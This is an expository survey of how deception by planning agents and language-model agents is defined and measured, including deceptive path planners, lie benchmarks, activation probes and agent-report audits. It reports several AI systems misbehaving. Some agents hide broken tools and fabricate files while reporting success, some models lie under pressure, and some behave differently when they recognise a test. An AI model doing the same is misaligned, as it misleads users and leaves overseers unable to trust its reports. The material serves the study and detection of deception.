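If there are several false goals, the smallest such value applies. In 50 test problems on video-game maps, the shortest routes had an average length of 215.9. Routes that went to a false goal first were 74% longer, averaging 375.2. The shortest routes that were deceptive at every step up to the last possible point were 15% longer than the shortest routes overall.

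This definition also covers agents that aren't trying to deceive anyone. If all the goals are equally likely at the start, a parked van already counts as deceptive. In the same tests, 40% of the ordinary shortest routes counted as deceptive halfway through the stretch where deception was possible.

Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues (2021), in *A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction*, extend the idea from goals to anything an observer might believe about an agent, such as its abilities or costs. Each complete set of such assumptions is a model M. Apart from a constant factor, their two scores are

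Deception = −P(true model | path)

Obfuscation = H(M | path)

where H is entropy. The observer's list also includes the hypothesis that none of her models is right. This matters because an agent can lower the probability of its true model without making her believe any particular falsehood. A robot that moves erratically may only convince her that she doesn't understand it. Sreedharan and colleagues describe such behaviour as confusing the user, but it still gets a high deception score by their formula.

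People do seem to reason this way. *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which participants saw an office robot take an odd route. They knew that it might be fetching coffee or mail, or doing something else. 27 of 30 participants answered that it was fetching neither, although the route made the mail unreachable and an observer who considered only those two goals would have concluded that the robot wanted coffee. So an agent that exaggerates too much could fail to convince observers of its false goal.

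### Testing the plans on people

Savas, Verginis and Topcu (2021), in *Deceptive Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, built a planner that gives each step a cost:

1 + P(true goal) − P(most probable false goal)

The planner minimises the total cost while reaching the true goal. In the van example, the direct route costs 10.1, driving north first costs 6.6, and starting with one block east costs 5.6, so the planner would choose the two-block detour over the ambiguous route. A second version of the cost adds up the differences between the goals' probabilities, which favours ambiguous routes.

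Savas and colleagues compared their exaggerating planner with three alternatives:

- Masters and Sardina's simple strategy of visiting a false goal first
- a method from Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa (2015), in *Deceptive robot motion*, which starts with the direct path and improves it by small adjustments
- the shortest path

In the first study, 320 online participants each saw the first 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of one path through a grid with obstacles and two possible goals. They guessed the goal and rated their confidence. Participants guessed wrong ten times as often with the new planner as with the shortest path, and twice as often as with the method of Dragan and colleagues. The new planner and the visit-a-false-goal strategy were both significantly more deceptive than the other two methods.

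In a second study, with 240 participants and four possible goals, the new planner did significantly better than the simple strategy. The simple strategy picks the false goal nearest the true one, and on this map that produced the same path as not deceiving at all. The new planner did not differ significantly from the method of Dragan and colleagues on participants' first guesses, but it did when participants could also name a second most likely goal.

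An observer can guess wrong without holding a false belief, since someone with no idea which of two goals is right will still guess wrong half the time. The confidence ratings help to distinguish false beliefs from mere guesses, and the ten-to-one difference is hard to explain by guessing alone. The studies provide little evidence about hiding a goal, because Savas and colleagues tested only exaggerated paths.

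In *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2021) tested whether an agent could hide its goal from people. Although the 69 participants were "non-naïve", they identified the goal less reliably when the agent hid it than when the agent behaved honestly. The goal became clearer as the agent took more actions.

### Diversionary, targeted and equivocal deception

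*Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization* (Kim, Benvenuti and colleagues, 2025) considers an adversary who has recorded many of a system's paths. She uses inverse reinforcement learning to infer the rewards that best explain the system's behaviour, and takes the states with the highest rewards to be its goals. The paper defines three kinds of deception by what she concludes.

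- **Diversionary:** her inference about the goals is wrong in any way.
- **Targeted:** she infers a particular set of false goals that the designer has chosen.
- **Equivocal:** she infers that the true goals and a chosen set of false ones are equally likely to explain the behaviour.

The planner produces each kind by maximising the system's reward plus a deception term with weight β. Let x be the expected number of times the system takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less, and let x* be the same quantity for the best plan without deception.

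| Kind | Deception term | What it encourages |
|---|---|---|
| Diversionary | +β Σ (x − x*)² | Behaving differently from the best honest plan |
| Targeted | −β Σ (x − x_tar)² | Imitating a pattern, x_tar, that suggests the false goals |
| Equivocal | −β (true-goal total − false-goal total)² | Visiting true and false goals equally often |

Kim and colleagues also prove limits on how much reward the system can lose. For diversionary deception, the argument starts from the fact that the planner could always have chosen x*, which makes the deception term zero. If it chooses another plan, the deception term must at least make up for the lost reward, so the loss is at most β Σ (x − x*)². Since x can't be arbitrarily large, this gives

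L ≤ (β / R*) · (Σ x*² + 1 / (1 − γ)²)

where L is the fraction of the optimal reward R* that the system loses, and γ, between 0 and 1, is how much each later step counts relative to the one before. The limit for equivocal deception is

L ≤ (β / R*) · (true-goal total − false-goal total)²

with both totals taken from x*. If the best honest plan already visits both sets equally often, equivocation is free. The limit for targeted deception also depends on the pattern the designer chooses, and all three limits grow in proportion to β.

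The test used a simulated network of five machines, some real and some decoys. The adversary attacks whichever machine seems most important, and without deception she picked a real one in at least 99 of 100 runs. The table gives results for the second of two set-ups for each kind, against an adversary that uses a neural network. The last column applies the proven limit at the same β.

| Kind | β | Attacks on a real machine, of 100 | Reward kept | Reward guaranteed |
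|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diversionary | 0.4 | 0 | 99.07% | 67% |
| Targeted | 0.02 | 0 | 99.90% | 98% |
| Equivocal | 50 | 34 | 99.98% | 96% |

In both set-ups, the system kept between 98.04% and 99.99% of its reward. One likely reason is that each decoy's rewards are only 1% of a real machine's, so the system loses almost nothing when decoys behave strangely. An agent that has to take the detour itself may lose more. In a simulation by Savas and colleagues on the streets of Manhattan, an agent that needed an 80% chance of arriving within 30 minutes had no time to deceive and took a shortest route. With 40 minutes, it first headed for the false goal.

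A higher β doesn't always mislead the adversary more. In the first diversionary set-up, she never attacked the real machine at β = 0.4, but attacked it in 42 of 100 runs at β = 0.9. The diversionary term rewards behaviour that differs from x*, whether or not it leads the adversary to the wrong machine.

### Observers who learn

Masters and Sardina assume that the observer doesn't expect deception, which they consider reasonable only for first or single encounters. Dragan and colleagues found that the best strategy for a single encounter stopped working when a robot had to deceive repeatedly. *Preserving the Privacy of Reward Functions in MDPs through Deception* (2024) makes the related criticism that planners optimising deception on one path can give away the reward function over many paths.

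In *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave the observer a neural network that learned the true destination after each of 400 trips. The observer could soon infer the agent's destination from fixed deceptive routes. Their planner predicts how the observer will learn and keeps changing its routes. It kept the true goal's probability lower than any other method did, though its paths were slightly longer. Whether a route is deceptive therefore depends on what the observer has already learned.

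### Whether this is deception in the traditional sense

An agent can deceive an observer without making a statement, just as someone can pack a bag to mislead a thief. The observer bases its belief about the agent's goal on the path the agent takes.

The two methods differ in whether the agent itself intends to deceive. The cost function of Savas and colleagues contains the observer's probabilities. If she were certain of the false goal whatever the agent did, every path would have zero cost, and the planner would take the shortest. The agent therefore makes its detour because of what she will believe, much as the intention test in structural causal games requires. The objectives of Kim and colleagues contain only patterns of visits, not the adversary's probabilities. Fixing the adversary's belief would leave the plan unchanged, so by the same test the designers intend the deception and the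 system doesn't. Kim and colleagues' definition of diversionary deception doesn't require intention, so an honest system would meet it if the adversary made a mistake.

An agent can also hide its goal without giving the observer a false belief about it. A robber who assigns a probability of 0.5 each to the bank and the jeweller's believes nothing false about where the van is going. Mahon would say that the driver has kept her in the dark, while Chisholm and Feehan would count this as deception because she never acquires the true belief. She may still be wrong about something else if she assumes that the driver chose the route without thinking of her.

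Equivocal deception is harder to classify because Kim and colleagues describe it in two ways. Under their definition, the adversary is uncertain because she considers two explanations equally likely. Their network experiment instead tests whether she infers that a decoy is as important as the real machine, which is a false belief.

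## Applying the definitions to language-model agents

The cost function in Savas and colleagues' planner shows why the agent takes a detour, but a language model comes with no comparable statement of its goals. To apply a definition of deception to a language model, a tester has to work out what the model believes, what it is trying to achieve by saying something, and whom it is addressing.

Anyone applying these definitions can easily overlook who the audience is. A model that writes a false press release at a user's request doesn't deceive the user, but it may help the user deceive the public. If a model plays a dishonest guard in a fictional scene, it may have no target, because its only real reader knows the scene is fictional.

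### Asking the model when it has no reason to lie

One way to find out what a model believes is to ask it in a neutral setting. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines lying as making a statement S that differs from the model's belief B, "with the intent of causing a receiver to believe S is true". The benchmark has 1,500 test cases, each about a fact with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%.

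1. The model receives a "pressure prompt", which describes a situation where a false statement would be useful.
2. In separate conversations, the testers ask the model about the same fact three times without any pressure. For yes-or-no facts, they add two indirect questions.
3. Another language model works out which answer, if any, each response commits to.
4. A program compares the statement made under pressure with the belief. If they differ, the model has lied.

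This procedure separates lying from hallucination, in which a model produces false information without knowing better.

| | The model's belief is true | The model's belief is false |
|---|---|---|
| It says what it believes | Honest and accurate | Honest but mistaken |
| It says the opposite | A lie, and false | A lie that happens to be true |

Ibbieta's answer about the cemetery belongs in the bottom right cell, and a typical hallucination in the top right. The distinction affects how models rank. Across 27 models, Ren and colleagues found that those trained with more computation tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). Among the ten models whose rates they list, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in the smallest share of cases (26.6%) and Grok 2 in the largest (63.0%).

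A model may also have no belief either way. Suppose it gives three different poverty rates in the neutral conversations, then writes a confident speech that puts the rate at 4%. The test records no belief and therefore no lie. But the speech fits Sakama and colleagues' formula for bullshit, in which the speaker believes neither p nor ¬p. If the model also intends the audience to believe the figure, it meets Carson's weaker condition, as Michael did in the bridge example.

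The honesty score is one minus the share of all cases in which the model lies, so a model can score higher simply because it has no consistent belief to contradict in many cases. If a model has no consistent belief in 40 of 100 cases and lies in 30 of the other 60, it scores 70%, although it lied in half of the cases where it had a belief. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which uses the same benchmark, also gives a normalised score that counts only cases where the testers could identify what the model knew.

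### When the neutral answer is the wrong comparison

The method assumes that a model keeps its belief when the conversation changes. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* reports an experiment in which Google DeepMind researchers used the opening instructions to tell Gemini, their company's model, that it was Qwen, a different model. Gemini then said it was Qwen, and the researchers had great difficulty getting it to say otherwise. The effect disappeared when they told it to "pretend" to be Qwen. They conclude that the first instruction probably changed what Gemini believed about itself. A tester who compared "I am Qwen" with Gemini's usual answer would record a lie, even though the model was arguably being honest.

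The researchers found a different problem with the pressure prompts. In one, the model plays a secret service agent whose facility has had a security breach, and the President asks whether the documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that they were, but it also described its own ramrod-straight posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. The President is fictional, and if Gemini treated the prompt as a writing exercise, it did not intend to mislead its reader.

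Ren and colleagues anticipated some of this by excluding obviously fictional scenes and prompts that might change a model's beliefs. They also asked GPT-4o afterwards, in a way meant to take it out of its role, whether its statement had been true. Its answers agreed with their labels in 83.6% of the clear cases. This is good evidence that GPT-4o could tell which statements were false, but it doesn't show an intention to deceive, because a model that had only been playing a role would give the same answers. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that they built the intent into the prompts and did not check for it.

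It can even be unclear whether the model has asserted anything, just as people disagree about whether a ghostwriter asserts what they write. *Just Ask Jev* (2026), which evaluates an automatic detector of misbehaviour, describes a case where a user's draft claims that George Washington Carver is best known for inventing peanut butter, and the model continues the draft. The benchmark's judge recorded no commitment to the claim, while the detector counted the continuation as asserting it. Disagreements of this kind made up 11 of the detector's 13 false alarms on that part of the benchmark.

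### Inferring belief from conduct

A tester can also infer a model's belief from how the model uses it, much as the definition in structural causal games does. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained language models to treat the user as a woman or as a man, and to deny knowing the user's gender. When a user asked one of these models to translate "Yesterday I went to the bakery" into French, it wrote "je suis allée", the form a woman would use. When asked directly, it said it had no information about the user's gender. The translation is good evidence that this denial contradicted what the model believed.

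A single translation could still be a trained habit, so Cooney and colleagues tested the models on other tasks that the training had not covered. The models based on Qwen 3.6 27B acted on the hidden belief in 78% of these tasks, and those based on Qwen 3.5 27B in 60%. A model that held the belief could still score below 100%, because some of the tasks allowed a good answer that didn't depend on gender.

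A model's behavior is harder to interpret when the tester doesn't know its goal. If a hungry dog walks past a bowl of food, we can infer that it hasn't noticed the bowl, because we are sure it wants food. If a language model gives a wrong answer, it may be trying to help without knowing the right one, or it may know the right one and be trying to mislead. *Just Ask Jev* gives some idea of how much knowing the goal helps. On a second benchmark, DeceptionBench, telling the detector the model's deceptive goal raised its score from 0.926 to 0.976, where 1 is perfect. Adding the true facts raised it by only another 0.003.

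When a model only talks, a tester has little behavior other than its statements to judge it by. If it says one thing and later says the opposite, neither statement is better evidence of what it really believes. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* suggests studying agents that use tools, because their actions can contradict their words.

Even a clear falsehood may be a reflex. The same paper describes a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may have learned only that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining at an owner who plainly doesn't believe it, that suggests a reflex, whereas a poker player would stop bluffing if the bluff had no chance of working. A language model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably more like the dog.

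In one test, a user told the model Gemma that a correct answer would help build a weapon, and asked it to answer with a single letter. Gemma gave a wrong letter, then explained that it had done so to disrupt the user's goal. Gemma knowingly gave a false answer, but a deceiver who wanted the user to believe it wouldn't have added the explanation.

### Looking inside the model

Researchers can try to avoid these ambiguities by reading the model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. They train a simple classifier, called a probe, to distinguish the activations that accompany lies from those that accompany honest answers. The method still needs examples that someone has correctly labelled as lies.

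Cooney and colleagues argue that many existing examples of lying models may be mislabeled. Training a model to say that the sky is green could leave it believing that the sky is blue, convince it that the sky is green, or give it a reflex that involves neither belief. It lies only in the first case. They surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to misbehave, and found little evidence that most of those models held the beliefs their statements supposedly contradicted.

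Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 models of their own, which describe their hidden behaviour in their written reasoning but deny it when asked. They discarded any response whose reasoning showed no clear sign that the model held the relevant beliefs. They then compared four detectors' performance on these trained lies with their performance on lies requested in a prompt. The table gives median balanced accuracy, the average of the detector's success rates on lies and on honest answers. Guessing would score 0.5.

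| What the detector reads | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Activations during the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Activations when the model replies to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Probabilities of yes and no on unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The remaining detector was another language model that read the written reasoning. It scored 0.82 on the trained lies, but Cooney and colleagues had selected those lies by looking for the belief in the same reasoning, so the comparison favoured it.

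Researchers can't easily build a certified test set of a trained model's lies without limiting it to lies that can already be detected. To certify that the model is lying, they have to show that it believes what it says is false, and any method that shows this also detects the lie. Results on these test sets therefore don't show how well detectors would do on lies that no method has yet caught.

Deception may also have no uniform internal representation for a probe to find. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* compares deception to a discovered attack in chess, a move that uncovers a threat from another piece. A program might play many discovered attacks just by searching for good moves, without representing "discovered attack" anywhere, and an opponent might still benefit from noticing the habit. Similarly, "it wants to mislead the user" could accurately summarize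 a model's behavior without referring to any single state inside it. Some tendencies do have a simple internal counterpart. Refusal, for instance, seems to depend on a particular direction in a model's activations. Whether deception has such a counterpart is an empirical question, and the poor transfer from prompted to trained lies is some evidence that these probes had not found one.

Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors might help with an audit but can't support confident claims about a model's beliefs, such as the claim that a model is at least 95% likely not to believe it has a particular goal. Researchers who need a definition they can apply today have mostly chosen a less demanding one.

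### Strategic deception

Apollo Research's conceptual essay *Understanding strategic deception and deceptive alignment* defines strategic deception as "attempting to systematically cause a false belief" in someone else to bring about a result. This definition drops the condition that the deception must succeed. It also replaces intention with usefulness to a goal, which Apollo Research considers nearly the same in theory but much easier to establish in practice.

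The definition also leaves out the believe-false condition, partly because Apollo Research thinks the wording already implies it. Whether it does depends on how one reads "attempting to cause a false belief". The estate agent who sincerely believes in the renovation tells every customer about it in order to let the flat, and the belief he is trying to cause is false. He is a strategic deceiver if the belief only has to be false, but not if he also has to think it is false. Under the second reading, a tester has to know what he believes.

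In Apollo Research's definition, "systematically" seems to require a lie that serves a goal rather than a lie that recurs. One of its examples is a single lie that GPT-4 told a worker on the website TaskRabbit so that the worker would solve a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out bots. A pathological liar who tells many people incoherent stories doesn't qualify.

The AI's goal can be the hardest part to establish. In another example, a user asks an AI to book a flight to Canada. Flights are available, but the AI books one to Germany and says there were none to Canada. Apollo Research calls this strategic deception if the Germany booking serves the AI's own goals and "deception for unclear reasons" otherwise, although the user ends up with the same wrong ticket and false belief either way.

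### Reports that contradict the record

An agent that uses tools leaves a record of its actions, which a tester can compare with what it tells the user. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, borrow the idea of "upward" deception from studies of employees who hide failures from their managers. Let g be the user's goal, τ the full record of what the agent did, and R its final report. The function Φ equals 1 if the goal appears to have been met and 0 if not, judging from either the record or the report. Upward deception occurs when

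Φ(R, g) > Φ(τ, g)

Both values are 0 or 1, so this holds only if the report indicates success and the record shows failure. The agent that sent a made-up file instead of the return label meets the definition.

Guo and colleagues gave 11 models 200 tasks that they couldn't properly complete, for example because the tool for reading a file was broken. None of the prompts encouraged dishonesty. When the tool was broken, Kimi-k2 failed to mention the problem in 97.5% of cases, and GPT-4.1, the best model on this task, failed to mention it in 27.5%. In another task, the requested file was unreadable, but a file with a similar name was next to it. GLM-4.5 used the similar file without saying so in 90% of cases. Some agents that couldn't download a document wrote one themselves and saved it as if they had downloaded it.

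The inequality has no term for belief, intention or benefit, and it can hold even if the user doesn't believe the report. An agent that misreads its results and sincerely reports success therefore counts as an upward deceiver. An honest misreading is less plausible in the broken-tool cases, because the agent had received an error message. It is more plausible where the file opened normally but didn't contain the answer, and agents reported problems even less often in those cases. Guo and colleagues also found that strict output formats made upward deception much more frequent. An agent that must answer a multiple-choice question with one letter may leave out the failure because the format has no room for it.

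A single report can combine a lie with indifference to the truth. Suppose an agent can't open the file containing a company's accounts, guesses that profits were 4 million, and writes, "According to the file, profits were 4 million." The agent shows indifference to the truth by presenting a guess as knowledge when it has no belief about the profits. "According to the file" is a lie, because the agent got an error message when it tried to open the file and so had good grounds for knowing that the phrase was false.

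The definition misses lies about why a task failed. The AI that booked Germany admitted that it hadn't booked Canada, so Φ is 0 for both its report and its record. But it lied about the reason, and the inequality does not count that lie.

### Messages in a signalling game

Like biologists, Taylor and Bergen (2025) leave intention out of their definition of deception, because researchers don't know how far it makes sense to attribute intentions to their subjects, in this case language models. In *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, they count an output as deceptive if it communicates the opposite of a truth available to the model, and if a credulous, rational listener who acted on it would help the model achieve the goal in its instructions. The listener is hypothetical, so an output can be deceptive even if it deceives nobody. The first requirement excludes hallucination,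 at least when the truth is in front of the model. The second defines what benefits a model by the goal in its instructions, rather than by its training reward or the objective it seems to pursue.

Taylor and Bergen's experiment uses games with two players and two options, A and B. The model secretly chooses an option and sends the other player a message in its own words. The other player then chooses. If the model picks A and writes "I've decided to choose B", it has misrepresented its action. They tested 18 models, with 144 trials per condition, and varied three factors.

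- **The payoffs.** In Matching Pennies, one player's gain is the other's loss. In Stag Hunt, both do best by coordinating. In a game they call Nihilism, every payoff is zero.
- **The order of play.** In some trials the other player has already chosen, so the message can't affect anything.
- **A reminder.** Some prompts add, "Remember that lying is morally wrong."

All 18 models misrepresented their actions in at least some conditions, and they generally did so more when it could give them an advantage. Models that did better on separate reasoning tests tended to misrepresent their actions more.

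The zero-payoff game shows how often a model contradicts itself for no reason. If a model misstated its choice in 20% of trials there and in 60% in Matching Pennies, the payoffs would probably account for the difference of 40 percentage points. But this would not tell a tester which of the false messages in Matching Pennies were the deceptive ones. (These percentages are only an illustration.)

Changing the order of play can produce evidence of intention, which Taylor and Bergen's functional definition does not require. Researchers fix the other player's decision and check whether the model still sends the false message. This is close to the intention test that Ward and colleagues proposed for causal games. A model that lies only when the other player has yet to choose behaves as if it lies to influence that choice.

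### Broken promises

Shi (2026), in *The Structure of Deception*, a master's thesis, starts from the definition in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, by which deception is output that systematically induces or maintains false beliefs. In its first experiment, on games where agents announce what they will do, an agent lies whenever

action ≠ announcement

Nine models played six games, including one where players choose how many fish to catch from a shared lake, whose stock collapses if they take too many. On average, the models departed from the announcement in 56.6% of scenarios. Shi sorts these departures by who benefits, then calculates how often models made each kind when the game allowed it.

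| Kind of departure | Effect on the agent | Effect on the group | Share of opportunities taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | Gains | No worse off | 72.9% |
| Selfish | Gains | Worse off | 38.4% |
| Altruistic | No gain | Better off | 27.7% |
| Sabotaging | No gain | No better off | 19.3% |

An agent that announces a catch of five fish but takes two to save the lake has told an altruistic lie by this test. If the agent was instructed to maximise its own catch, the lie isn't deception under Taylor and Bergen's definition, because the false announcement didn't serve that goal.

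A more basic problem with calling the 56.6% lies is that the models hadn't made the promises they broke, and the other players didn't exist. Shi assigned the announcements so that every model would face the same choices, and tested one model at a time against invented opponents. A judge model scored the reasoning behind 20,428 of the departures for awareness, and for most models the majority fell in the lowest two of five levels. At the lowest level, the reasoning doesn't mention the announcement. These agents seem to have been indifferent to the announcement rather than determined to mislead anyone with it.

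Shi's second experiment lets the agents make their own promises. Five agents play ten rounds, and in each round an agent writes a private plan, announces an action publicly, and then acts. Shi calls a broken promise premeditated if the announcement also differed from the plan:

premeditation rate = (cases where action ≠ announcement and announcement ≠ plan) / (cases where action ≠ announcement)

The rate was often above 90% in the games with the most broken promises. The same model could break almost every promise in one game and none in another.

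This is much better evidence of a false promise, since the agent wrote down a different intention before speaking. But the formula doesn't require the final action to match the plan. Suppose an agent plans to catch three fish, hears the first announcements and sincerely promises four, then hears the rest and takes two. The plan and the action both differ from the promise, so the case counts as premeditated, although the agent only changed its mind twice. With only two options, a plan and an action that both differ from the promise must be the same.

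In a third experiment, four copies of GPT-5.4 gathered food and water for a shared settlement and could send each other any messages they liked. Shi compared each agent's messages with what it had seen, and its plans with what it then said or left out. An agent-round is one agent's turn in one round.

| Agents' private goals | Deceptive messages | Agent-rounds with premeditated deception |
|---|---|---|
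| All shared | 28.65% | 4.75% |
| Mixed | 19.31% | 10.15% |
| All competitive | 21.65% | 24.65% |

The agents with a shared goal were the most deceptive when judged by their messages but the least deceptive when judged by their plans. They often made up observations without having planned to. The competitive agents more often planned to withhold what they knew and then sent no message, so their withholding did not show up in a count of false messages. Whether their silence deceived the other agents depends on what those agents assumed. An agent that hears nothing about a food store may wrongly conclude that there isn't one, or may not know whether there is.

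### What the working definitions leave out

The table compares the conditions in these definitions, with the rule from Shi's announcement games in the last row.

| Definition | What the output must conflict with | Intent | Goal or benefit | Can silence count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | The model's own belief | Required, but assumed from the prompt | No | No |
| Apollo Research | The facts, or perhaps the model's belief | A goal-directed attempt | Yes | Yes |
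| Guo and colleagues | The record of what the agent did | No | No | Yes, if the report hides a failure |
| Taylor and Bergen | A truth available to the model | No | The goal in its instructions | No |
| Shi | The agent's later action | No | No | No |

None of the definitions used to test language-model agents requires the target to end up with a false belief, because a tester usually has no target whose beliefs can be checked. Measures such as belief misalignment do include a target, but only a modelled one.

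Benchmarks also tend to leave out silence and misleading truths. Shi surveyed 50 benchmarks and found that all test for made-up content, nine for omissions, and three for true statements that mislead. Most would therefore miss the estate agent's remark about the shining parquet. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) describes a newer benchmark, Liars' Bench, whose scenarios include omission and evasion through irrelevant truths.

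### Release decisions and conduct in use

The choice of definition now affects which models reach the public. In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* that the model had fallen short on safety. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, writes that it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within its authorised scope and one of how it reported its actions.

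The reporting evaluation resembles Guo and colleagues' comparison of a report with a record. A company can act on the result of such a comparison without deciding whether the model meant to mislead anyone. To establish strategic deception, OpenAI would also have had to show what goal the false reports served.

A good result is harder to rely on, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. When the Google DeepMind researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Pro who had probably written the prompts in Ren and colleagues' benchmark, it very often named an AI safety researcher or a machine-learning engineer, but it rarely gave those answers for prompts from real applications. Apollo Research uses "deceptive alignment" for the most worrying version, in which a model uses strategic deception to pursue goals its designers didn't intend, and behaves well whenever it thinks they are watching.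 If such a model reported honestly during testing, it would be doing so to deceive its designers.

A bad result can be misleading too, since a model that recognises a test and takes the situation for fiction may say false things it wouldn't say to a real user. This is probably less of a problem in tasks with ordinary faults, such as a broken file reader, than in scenes with presidents and secret agents. Apollo Research also recommends examining the model's training data, training procedure and earlier versions, which may show how a tendency to deceive developed even if the final model conceals it.

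## The properties used to compare models of deception

Most tests for language-model agents classify an output as deceptive or not without describing how the agent chose it or whether the target could have detected the deception. Models of deception are supposed to describe both, though some describe more than others. In the handbook edited by Castagna and colleagues, Sarkadi compares three dialogue models by six properties. These properties describe what a researcher can use a model to study, whereas Heidenreich's conditions test whether a definition picks out the right acts.

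### Sarkadi's six properties

1. **Explainability.** The model has to let an observer tell whether deception took place, why, and under which conditions. It should also show whether anyone could have prevented it.
2. **Unintended deception.** The model has to include cases where an agent isn't trying to deceive but its words deceive the target anyway.
3. **Uncertainty.** The deceiver has to estimate its chance of success, and agents have to trust each other to different degrees.
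4. **Storytelling.** An agent has to be able to arrange its arguments into a meaningful chain of events, like a defendant whose invented story persuades a jury to acquit.
5. **Detection.** The model has to represent how and why a target might detect deception. A tendency to believe or disbelieve isn't enough, so a sceptical buyer who reverses whatever she hears doesn't qualify, even when this protects her from a lie.
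6. **Implementation.** Someone has to have turned the model into a working program. Sarkadi considers this desirable but not necessary. It lets other researchers try the model on new scenarios, and it makes the model more transparent because they can read the code.

| Model | Explainability | Unintended deception | Uncertainty | Storytelling | Detection | Implementation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
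| Panisson and colleagues' car dealer (2018) | Yes | – | – | – | – | Yes |
| The storytelling model (2019) | Yes | – | – | Yes | Yes | – |
| The uncertainty model (2019) | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – | Yes |

### Weaknesses of the comparison

All three models have explainability, so that column is more useful for contrasting them with systems outside the table. Sarkadi criticizes programs that learn from data to generate or spot fake news for leaving out the deceiver's intention, theory of mind and reasoning. Compared with those programs, all three models explain a great deal. But in 2024 Sarkadi conceded that implementations of such models usually lack automated, user-friendly explanations, so a customer can't find out why the car dealer lied, although a programmer can from its code. The models would also differ if the column covered the conditions for deception separately, because the 2018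 dealer acts with complete certainty and so can't show how much trust a lie needs.

The other columns also obscure differences between models. In the results of Sarkadi and colleagues, a column headed "Deception" gives a yes or no for each combination of personalities, trust and estimated success. Eight combinations get a yes, but in four of them the deceiver told the truth. Their definition makes deception an intention, so it excludes those four. The model gets its tick for producing such cases, whether or not it classifies them consistently. The storytelling model gets the same kind of tick for work that Sarkadi later called preliminary.

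Sarkadi co-wrote all three models and acknowledges that he chose the properties after building them. He based the properties on what the models could already do, so each property has at least one yes. He also notes that none of the three models covers how a deceiver might use its surroundings to mislead. A person who packs a bag to fool a thief does this. A seventh column for this property would have had no yes for any of the three models, but planners that mislead an observer by their route would probably have got one.

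Sarkadi set out requirements in advance for DAMAS, his proposed framework for analysing deception. DAMAS should represent enough about agents and their environment to answer "what if" questions, accept new models without changes to the old ones, and give explanations that an intelligence analyst can use. Researchers could score any model against these requirements without suspecting that they had been chosen to suit that model.

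### Which trade-offs are real

None of the three models has all six properties, but the properties don't necessarily conflict. Storytelling and implementation are compatible, since Sarkadi's survey lists an earlier engineered agent that tells deceptive stories in dialogue. Nothing obvious prevents a storyteller from also estimating its chance of success, although the computation grows quickly with the number of arguments in the story. If a story contains ten arguments and the interrogator might accept or reject each one, the deceiver has 1,024 combinations to consider.

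Sarkadi also compares whole approaches, arguing that models of deceptive strategy, such as path-planning, are simpler and more efficient in well-defined settings but leave out how the agents' knowledge changes. Kim and colleagues' planner fits this description. It works with patterns of visits and can calculate how much reward the agent gives up by deceiving. But Masters and Sardina's model includes an observer who updates her probabilities as the agent moves, so a strategic model can be efficient and still represent changing beliefs.

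A more convincing trade-off is between explaining an act by mental states and verifying that explanation. Shkolnikov notes that even old poker-playing computers harmed gamblers, which anyone could establish without considering what the computers intended. It is harder to establish whether deception explains why a system chose its output. A functional definition like the one in *AI Deception* is easier to test because it doesn't require that explanation.

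The definition in structural causal games only partly avoids this trade-off. Starace and colleagues suggest that it does avoid it, because its criteria for belief and intention can be tested without access to a system's internal representations, but Ward and colleagues warn that behaviour may not be enough to identify belief or intention. The trade-off is milder for a program like the car dealer, because a researcher can read its beliefs and goals directly.

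A model that uses degrees of belief can still give clear verdicts if it sets a threshold. In the uncertainty model, a sceptical buyer whose trust is 0.75 believes what she hears, and one whose trust is 0.74 believes the opposite. The verdict is arbitrary for buyers close to the threshold. Unlike a yes-or-no model, though, a graded model can give the degree of belief as well as the verdict. The main drawback is that two researchers with different thresholds can reach opposite verdicts on the same case.

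Exactness conflicts with scale. Sahbane and colleagues' check for deception goes through every combination of chance outcomes. Ten independent yes-or-no events produce 1,024 combinations, and 50 produce more than a quadrillion. A compact diagram doesn't remove this problem. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) credits causal games with advantages in explainability and complexity over game trees, which branch at every event and decision. The war game needs a tree with eight endings but a causal graph with only five variables. Adding ten yes-or-no events would give the tree 8,192 endings and the graph 15 variables, but the check would still have to go through 1,024 times as many combinations.

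It may also be harder to find an honest policy than to check one. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (2025) proves a similar result for several kinds of debate game. A computer can calculate a given policy's error in time that grows only moderately with the size of the game's description. Deciding whether any policy has zero error is NP-complete, so most computer scientists believe no method is fast in every case. The proof isn't about deception, but a similar gap would matter for shielding, which requires an honest policy to start from.

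A tester who can't check everything can test a random sample of rounds. If 3,000 random rounds contain no deception, she can be 95% confident that the agent deceives in fewer than one round in a thousand. This is often enough, but not if the agent deceives only in one rare and important situation. More certainty requires testing more rounds, so the tester can choose how far to go.

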